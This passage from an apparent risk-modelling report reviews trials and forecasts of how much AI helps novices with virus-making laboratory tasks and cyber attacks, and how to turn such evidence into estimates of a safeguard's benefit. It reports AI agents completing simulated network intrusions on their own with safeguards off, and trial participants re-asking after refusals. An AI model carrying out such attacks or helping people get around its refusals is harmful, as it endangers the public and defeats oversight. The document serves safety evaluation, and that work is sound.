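The 2025 trial offers some evidence that participants got less from AI than they could have. In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a cell culture or an unfamiliar machine might have got them better advice. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments AI models use to process text). The organisers also barred participants from studying the tasks or using AI for them outside the sessions, so participants had less time to experiment with the models than a determined attacker would.

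People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, and neither were people who uploaded more images (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). If poor use were the main problem, heavier users would probably have done better. But nobody randomly assigned people to use AI more or less. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

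Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. The two arms reported similar frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's loss of confidence to the limits of AI rather than to the difficulty of the work. Both arms also rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

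Participants' confidence may have fallen because they asked poor questions and blamed the model for the answers, or because they asked reasonable questions and noticed that the answers were wrong. Someone has to read the chat logs to find out which happened.

### What the chat logs and notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the AI arm's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the part of the cloning task where participants, before doing any physical work, had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. Participants could make both choices at a computer, so AI should have been especially useful at this stage.

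In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials were counted as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. These results suggested that novices knew what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones. They therefore checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

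| What happened to the AI arm in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong joining method | 4 |
| Had a workable approach but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 60 people who requested materials had an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original count. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked.

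The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that the older models were much more sensitive to badly written questions. Poor use and outdated models are therefore partly the same problem, because users need less skill with a model that can handle vague questions.

These findings weaken the argument that practical skill was the whole barrier. Someone who starts with the wrong pieces of DNA will fail however skilled they are, and a correct answer from a chatbot could prevent that mistake. Practical skill may still have been a large part of the barrier, since 17 people, more than half of those with a workable approach, also failed. But some of them may have failed for other reasons, such as running out of time or receiving bad advice at a later step.

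The 41% also doesn't show how the other 31 people would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these people might have made other mistakes in the laboratory. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. Even for those 29, the figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

If all 60 had started with a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That is 32% of the arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. This is an optimistic upper estimate of the effect of correct advice. The control arm never saw the models' mistakes but did only slightly better than the AI arm. To tell whether AI caused wrong choices or merely failed to prevent them, a modeller would need the same notebook count for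 the control arm.

Better cloning advice would also have had a limited effect on the trial's main outcome. Participants had to produce virus to finish the core sequence, and only 14 of the 77 people in the AI arm did. Even if all 14 had succeeded at the other two tasks, 18% of the arm would have finished, less than 12 percentage points above the control arm. AI would also have had to help more people produce virus to reach the 15-point difference that forecasters expected.

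Newer models may well help novices more, but researchers can't establish that by putting old questions to a new model, because a novice might ignore the correct answer, misapply it or fail at the next step. Only a new trial can measure how often that happens, and trials are slow. Righetti reports that the 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. Any laboratory result will therefore describe models that are at least slightly out of date, and checking old transcripts against new models is a cheap way to see whether the difference matters.

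### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis is relevant to an older argument about tacit knowledge. If most novices fail because they lack practical know-how, a chatbot that can supply everything in the literature will add little to their chances of success, and a safeguard on it will prevent little harm.

Jia and colleagues, a group of SecureBio scientists, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Some tacit knowledge is muscle memory, some is judgement that an expert could write down but usually doesn't, and some exists only in the shared habits of a team. The security risk depends on which of these an attacker needs. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills that people can learn fairly quickly, although they accept that expert judgement is a real barrier.

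They support this with evidence that many people already have basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. Some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

These numbers show that the skills are common, but they are weaker evidence of how easily someone can learn them alone. Most students have teachers who notice a bad habit or a contaminated dish, which a lone attacker would lack. The control arm's success at cell culture is better evidence for SecureBio's case, because those participants had no teacher. Hong and colleagues likewise take it as a challenge to the assumption that novices need direct mentoring to learn sterile technique and to judge the health of cells by eye.

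Some evidence also supports the reply that hands-on work still holds novices back. After eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, few people in either arm could produce virus. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants preferred YouTube because watching someone do a task teaches some skills better than text can. If so, even perfect written advice from a model would leave a gap in novices' skills, although a model that could watch them work might narrow it.

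The two sides disagree mainly about which skills a real attack requires and how long an attacker will practise. A trial could settle part of the dispute by having some participants start with a correct plan. If they succeeded far more often than the rest, planning would be a major barrier. If they didn't, the barrier would more likely be practical skill. Until someone runs such a trial, tacit knowledge isn't a sufficient reason for a modeller to set uplift to zero.

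### Whether forecasters usually expect too much

A modeller who has checked all six explanations may still suspect that people tend to overestimate what experiments will find. The best evidence on this comes from the social sciences. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

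Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate, which fits the virologists' poor forecasts of the laboratory trial. Higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy. Some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies, so a forecaster's past record is a better guide to accuracy than their expertise or confidence.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of even a small group also helps, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the forecasts. Trial planners can use the adjusted forecasts to decide how many people to recruit. But nobody has shown that the right amount of shrinkage for forecasts about a cash grant or a teaching programme is also right for forecasts about AI in a laboratory.

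Forecasts from AI models are a possible alternative to a panel. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of recent studies, nearly all randomized, and compared their forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. The sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. For three recent models, the slope of the line relating real effects to forecasts was between 0.86 and 0.90, so when a model forecast one effect to be ten points larger than another, the real gap averaged about nine points.

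That is a small error compared with the laboratory forecast, which was about seven times the pooled estimate. Economics trials differ from laboratory biology, and nobody knows whether the models would forecast AI uplift as accurately. Vivalt also found that forecasts were more accurate when the study plan was longer, which is a reason to give any forecaster, human or AI, the full protocol.

### The software-developer trial

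Forecasters made a similar mistake about AI and programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip for almost every task decided whether the developer could use AI. Their main AI tool was Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

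| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Trial result | 19% longer |

The economists expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take about 61 minutes with it, but the trial result corresponds to 119 minutes. After they had finished, the developers still believed that AI had sped them up. Users' own ratings of AI can therefore be wrong in the same way as an expert estimate, so a modeller shouldn't use them to check one.

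Several explanations in the table don't account for this disagreement. The experts forecast exactly what the trial measured, were told its design in detail, and could earn money for accuracy. The 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but excludes any speed-up. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI were also fairly good, and had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times.

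Test scores and earlier studies are a more likely cause of the disagreement. AI had done well on programming tests, and earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. The developers in METR's trial instead worked on large, mature projects that they had known for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and unreliable AI output. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

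Lack of practice with AI is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. Nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be sure about any single cause.

Newer tools seem to have changed the result. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and the original experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% less time are at or beyond the limit of the returning developers' interval.

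METR considers its trial's estimates of AI uplift unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI may have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

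Future laboratory trials could have the same problem. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and as more people rely on AI, fewer may accept the risk of spending eight weeks without it. Those who join may also use AI when assigned to the control arm, although in 2025 only four of the 76 people in that arm reported using it for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. A modeller reading a new trial that finds low uplift should check how many people declined to join and how many in the control arm used AI anyway.

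## Expert estimates and human evidence for cyber attacks

Incident reports give modellers of cyber attacks some real data but rarely show how much AI contributed, so modellers still ask experts to estimate that. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published nine models that rely on such estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models and the panel of experts who supplied figures for one of them.

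### SaferAI's nine models

Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range in skill from amateurs who send phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or passwords, to state hackers engaged in espionage. In every model, expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the formula for a safeguard's benefit, n is the total number of attempts in a year (the first two factors multiplied together), p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success.

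AI can change all four factors. If it doubled the number of attackers, raised the chance of success by half and raised the damage by a fifth, yearly damage would be 3.6 times as high. SaferAI's main results are ratios of yearly damage like this one, so a modeller shouldn't use them as uplift ratios for a single attempt. Murray and colleagues report the ratio of success rates separately, as "efficacy uplift".

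The model estimates an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The attacker has to get through every step, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, and modest help at each step can have a larger combined effect. If an attack has six steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 70% to 80%, the overall chance rises from 12% to 26%.

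Murray and colleagues tied the effect of AI to two benchmarks: Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). They picked five problems of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each problem, they asked what value a factor would have if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve that problem and all the easier ones. The answers therefore describe an AI system without safeguards, as a safeguard model requires.

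They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA procedure, estimating before and after a discussion that superforecasters led. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, so the panel covered only one of the nine: a ransomware attack on a small company. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

### Why the experts disagreed about quantities

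The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already succeed at a step 60% of the time, AI can raise their success rate at most 1.67-fold, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues think that some of the variation also reflects uncertainty about what a benchmark score means outside the test. As the problems got harder, the experts disagreed more about quantities but not more about probabilities. That seems reasonable, since solving a hacking puzzle is decent evidence that a system can carry out a step of an attack, but poor evidence about how many people will turn to crime.

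The model multiplies its factors, so disagreements about them multiply too. Suppose two experts agree on every probability, but one gives estimates three times higher for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack. Their estimates of yearly damage will differ 27-fold. The panel's combined distribution for total damage with AI was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. A safeguard model uses expected harm, which is a mean, so a few very high estimates can determine much of the result.

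For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the panel with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. When they tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

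The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because five personas of one model may not provide five independent opinions. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder problem than for an easier one, which makes little sense when a system that can solve the harder problem can also solve the easier one.

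With the AI systems of late 2025, estimated yearly damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. The baseline estimates had long upper tails, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowered the mean even if they expected little change. A modeller who used the espionage result would conclude that a safeguard against such misuse increases damage.

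Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Most of the numbers come from a method they still consider experimental, the baseline data are sparse, and the models don't account for defenders improving. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kinds of attack to defend against first. They would prefer controlled trials of attack success with and without AI, but note that nobody could realistically run one on elite state hackers.

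### Trials of people with AI

Few public trials can be used to check estimates like these. In an early one at Meta, 62 volunteers attempted hacking challenges with the company's Llama 3 model. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that the model didn't significantly raise completion rates compared with a search engine, although novices benefited slightly. Success rates varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect, and the model is now long out of date.

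RAND ran a larger randomized trial, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), from September 2025 to January 2026. In the trial, 157 novices and technically trained people attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of linked challenges (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. With AI, the completion rate on the easiest attack was 18 percentage points higher for novices and five points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

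AI helped novices most with the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If this also happens outside a trial, AI could increase the number of attackers as well as their chance of success, since some people who would have given up at the start would carry on.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Because these figures leave out people who didn't finish, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. If AI lets slower people finish, they lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates how much AI helped.

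Safeguards probably reduced the measured uplift too. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. The trial's uplift differences are therefore likely too low for a safeguard model.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a network with permission to find its weaknesses. The trial matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, a system that can run commands and tools itself. Within the eight hours allowed, 13 of the 20 people with AI reached the network's internal systems, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. That is an uplift ratio of 4.3 and a difference of 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 69 points, ignoring the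 pairing.

Participants with AI also averaged more points for the weaknesses they found (66, against 27 for those without AI). But the highest score in the trial was 158, by a participant without AI, compared with 135 for the best participant with AI. One person's score is weak evidence, but the average uplift may not apply to the most skilled attackers.

It is hard to tell why this trial found so much more uplift than RAND's. Its participants used an agent rather than a chatbot, and Yu and colleagues chose a newer model whose safety measures rarely interrupted security work. The tasks and the participants' experience also differed.

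Hacking competitions provide more data but no random assignment. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one challenge, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Hack The Box reports that 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams succeeded, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the 27-point gap may partly reflect skill at using it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes another contest, in which people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores.

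None of these studies directly tests the SaferAI panel's estimates, which were about criminals attacking a small company. A fairer check would be to ask a panel to forecast the success rates in a cyber trial before the results are published, as Parry and colleagues did for the laboratory trial.

### When the AI does the work

RAND published the results of its trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, it published a second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that made the first look out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

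If an AI system can do a task unaided, a trial of people assisted by AI measures the wrong thing, because an attacker could hand the whole task to the system. In the 2025 trial, almost nobody in either arm completed the harder attacks, which implies uplift near zero. But if an agent reliably completes the same attacks, the success rate with AI (p1) is close to 100% for anyone who can install it, and uplift, measured as a difference, is nearly 100 percentage points. The trial's control arm is still useful, because a test of AI alone can't measure the success rate without AI (p0).

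| Task | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's harder attacks | Almost nobody finished | Almost nobody finished, with 2025 models | Solved all of them, with 2026 models |
| Reaching internal systems in the trial by Yu and colleagues | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | Failed in its one run |

The second row shows why a modeller can't always replace a human trial with a test of AI alone. The agent found many weaknesses on its own and scored 76, above the average for people who used it. But it never got into an internal system, while most of the people working with it did. A modeller can treat an AI's success rate without human help as a floor for p1, since an attacker could always leave the AI to work by itself. But uplift may still be large even if the AI fails on its own.

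AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, suggest that this floor rose quickly during 2026. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. That range has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same range.

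*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate could still be as low as 78% at 95% confidence. The median run took much longer than the five hours in the headline. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

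AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right condition for estimating p1. Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a similar real network. The range had automated protection but no active defenders, human or AI, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The range was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But Zorz notes that a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

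The success rate also depends heavily on the target. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, and solved none of the most difficult. Modellers therefore can't assume that a system that always succeeds on one range will do so on others. The model also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which fits poorly with SaferAI's assumption that a system able to solve one problem can solve all the easier ones.

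### What such tests leave to judgement

Tests of AI alone help estimate two inputs to a safeguard model: the chance of success and the cost of an attempt. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the average cost of a success. An AI model that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds three times in ten therefore costs about $167 per success. The cost of an attempt varies widely between AI models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long attempt on AISI's earlier range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although cheaper models may not get as far.

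Low costs also make it easy to try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and nobody notices the failures, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt on a test range costs only money, but in a real company it may alert the security team, who can then block the next one. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, though they warn that such tests are much more expensive and that the results would depend on the defenders' skill. AI may also help defenders fix weaknesses before anyone attacks, which tests of attack alone don't measure.

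The number of attackers remains a matter of judgement, because a test can show that almost anyone could afford an attempt but not how many people would make one. The number also depends on access to capable models, which a safeguard on a leading model may limit only for a while. Open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's filters, trailed the leading models by six to ten months in tests that AISI ran in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed.

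Damage is also hard to estimate from a test, because breaking into a network doesn't necessarily cause a loss. Incident data help, but Murray and colleagues describe large gaps in them. Victims may keep attacks secret to protect their reputations, undetected attacks go unreported, and attackers mostly reveal their successes. Ransom payments also vary a lot from year to year, and rare, very large losses may account for much of the expected damage.

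Tests of AI are therefore most useful for estimating the factor on which the SaferAI panel already agreed most. Testing it is still worthwhile, because experts can agree and be wrong. But even if tests measured p1 − p0 to within a few percentage points, experts who differed tenfold on the number of attempts and threefold on the damage would still differ 30-fold in their estimates of a safeguard's benefit.

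Better incident data could narrow that range. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. The database could show how often attackers use AI and what their attacks cost, but someone would still have to estimate how many of those attacks would have happened without AI.

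## Putting both kinds of evidence into a safeguard model

Trials can measure how often people succeed at a task, but a safeguard model also needs numbers that nobody can measure in advance, such as how many people will attack in a given year. Two published models of biological misuse show which inputs a trial can supply. Clymer and colleagues describe how an attacker's chance of success grows with time, and Righetti works out what a particular trial result would mean for the yearly risk of an epidemic.

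### Success as a function of time

The attacker in the model by Clymer and colleagues is a lone novice with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts supply every input except the effect of the safeguards. They estimate the number of attempts a year (n), the damage from each success (D), and a distribution, f(t), of how long attackers keep trying, because some people give up within weeks and others continue for years. They also estimate two curves: p0(t), the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds without the AI system, and p1(t), the same chance with an unprotected system, which they estimate using the results of capability tests. A separate test of the safeguards leads to a third curve, ps(t), the chance of success with the safeguards on.

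Expected yearly harm without the system (R0) and with the safeguarded system (Rs) is then:

R0 = n × D × ∫ p0(t) f(t) dt

Rs = n × D × ∫ ps(t) f(t) dt

uplift = Rs − R0

The integrals average the chance of success over all attackers, from the least to the most persistent. "Uplift" here means the extra harm that remains with the safeguards in place. The safeguards' benefit is the harm they remove, R1 − Rs, where R1 is calculated the same way but with p1(t).

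The paper's equation 2, for R0, mistakenly uses the with-AI curve p1(t) where the definitions require p0(t). Safeguards can only lower an attacker's chance of success, so with the equation as printed, Rs would never be higher than R0, and every AI system with a working safeguard would appear to reduce harm.

Righetti estimates that, of the would-be attackers who put in at least a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. In the July 2025 survey, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making a virus within three months, 3.5% within six and 7% within a year. The table combines the two sets of figures to show how the averaging works, assuming that efforts of under three months have no chance of success.

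| How long the attacker continues | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 points |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| All | 100% | | about 1% |

More than half of the successes come from the 8% of attackers who continue for at least a year. The 2025 laboratory trial covered only about a month of full-time work, so it supplies one point near the start of each curve. Some participants finished in that time, but they were making a harmless virus with materials supplied to them. Experts still have to estimate the rest of each curve.

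A trial's data on speed can help with that. If AI halved the time everyone needed, people who stop after three months would succeed as often as people who now work for six, and likewise for other lengths of time. The average chance of success would rise from about 1% to at least 1.7%, even if nobody's chance ever exceeded 7%. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, but found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks.

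Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to estimate success without AI. A modeller can improve on this by using a trial's control arm, which measures success directly for the part of an attack that the trial covers. In 2025, the virologists' median forecast for the control arm was more than four times too high. The modeller still has to rely on judgement for attempts, damage and persistence. A trial can't measure persistence because paid volunteers in a supervised laboratory continue or quit for different reasons than a terrorist would.

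The model also accounts for AI's effect on risk only through the time an attacker needs, so a modeller who expects AI to attract more attackers has to raise n separately. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose conservative versions of all of them.

### From a trial result to the risk of an epidemic

Righetti starts from a hypothetical trial result and estimates the risk from it. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and it defines an epidemic as an outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six factors to get expected yearly deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with PhDs, science graduates and everyone else, but uses the same values for all three for the last two.

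| Factor | Righetti's rating of the evidence | What a trial can supply |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | High | Nothing |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Low | Success rates with and without AI |
| Share of those who could also obtain materials, avoid detection and release the virus | Medium | Scores for written plans |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low | Nothing |
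| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Low | Nothing |
| Deaths if it does | High | Nothing |

The report's summary tables label the third factor as the share of people who "would still be caught", but the calculation uses it as a success rate. It is 67% for PhDs and, in most of the tables, 26% for the other two groups. Read literally, the label would mean that the PhDs, who are trained biologists, are the group most likely to fail.

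The main scenario assumes two trial results. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. In a second trial, graduates spend two weeks writing attack plans with AI, and judges give the plans an average of 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 study. Righetti estimates that if both happen and nobody adds safeguards, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

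That reflects more than a ten-point uplift, because the laboratory result changes only one number in the model and Righetti changes several others by judgement. The table below shows the effect of changing the inputs one at a time. Its totals come from simple multiplication, so they are slightly higher than those from Righetti's simulations.

| Change, added to those above it | Basis | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
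|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | Trial result | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | Judgement | 0.59% |
| Everyone else's rises from 0.1% to 1% | Judgement | 0.69% |
| Twice as many graduates and others try | Judgement | 1.14% |

The trial result alone accounts for about a third of the increase. The largest other change is in the number of people who try, and its effect depends on the success rates. Doubling the attempts by graduates and others would add 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk at the original rates, but it adds 0.45 points at the new ones. Righetti warns that such interactions are hard to measure and that ignoring them could lead to a large underestimate. Leaving the number of attempts unchanged is also a judgement, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

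The trial of written plans does not change any number in the model. Righetti reasons that AI would help people plan, but that the extra people who get through the laboratory stage would be less able than those who manage it today. Righetti expects these two effects to roughly cancel, so the success rate for the rest of the attack stays the same. That may be right, but no experiment has tested it.

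Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's. They had read a draft with the original estimates and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent agreement would be. Their uncertainty also grew with each step away from the laboratory. The typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of people who could carry out an attack, a factor of 100 for epidemic risk, and a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths. A better trial would mainly narrow the range for the number of people.

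The 2025 trial only partly tests the scenario, because it was shorter than the one in the scenario and did not require participants to make an influenza virus. The upper limit of its interval for the core sequence was 6.9 percentage points, so the mid-2025 models gave those participants less than a ten-point uplift on those tasks.

### What a laboratory result implies for outbreaks

Another approach is to ask forecasters directly how a trial result would change real-world risk. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the 2025 trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI arm finished the core tasks, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. If 25% finished, compared with 5% of the control arm, it was 0.7%, so a fivefold difference between the arms roughly doubled the forecast risk. If half of the AI arm finished, it was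 1.3%.

These figures make sense if most of the present risk does not come from novices. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% come from skilled attackers and accidental leaks, and that the remaining 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. A fivefold increase in that success then gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%, the median forecast. A tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the forecast of 1.3%. The respondents may not have reasoned this way, but the split is a convenient summary of their answers. Applying the trial's pooled ratio of 1.42 to the novice portion gives an outbreak risk of about 0.34%, an increase of only a seventh.

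Righetti's model has a similar structure. PhDs account for about three-quarters of its starting risk, so an elevenfold rise in graduates' success by itself only triples the total risk.

The right ratio therefore depends on the starting figure. If n and p0 describe novices, the modeller should use the laboratory ratio. If the starting figure is the total risk of an outbreak, the modeller should use the smaller ratio from the conditional forecasts. Applying the smaller ratio to novice figures would discount the same evidence twice.

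The conditional forecasts may still overstate what a trial result implies. A forecaster who imagines a quarter of novices succeeding probably also imagines AI that is much more useful to trained biologists. Part of the increase in their forecast would then reflect help to those biologists, which the trial didn't measure.

### Which tools the attacker would use instead

The simple benefit formula compares an unprotected AI system with no AI, but an attacker whom one system refuses may turn to another, such as an open-weight model without filters. If pa is the chance of success with the best tool the attacker could still get, and e is now the share of the gain over that tool that the safeguard removes, the formula becomes:

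benefit = n × D × e × (p1 − pa)

Suppose the chance of success is 1% without AI, 2% with the best open-weight model and 2.25% with a company's new model. Compared with no AI, the new model adds 1.25 percentage points. Its safeguard can remove at most 0.25 points of that, because people could still get the other 1 point from the open-weight model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) presents human trials as a direct measure of marginal uplift, which is what a model adds to the tools people already have. The measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use, as a trial from November 2026 illustrates. Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the AI company Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available.

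According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and nobody knew which model they had. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam plans and eight of the ten Kimi plans scored zero. One Kimi plan scored 56, and without it the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

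Reflection treats the result as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3 and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The first claim is about as strong as a trial of 20 people can support. The difference may also come more from Beam's refusals than from its knowledge. The two models had similar scores on the virology test, but in a separate test Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%.

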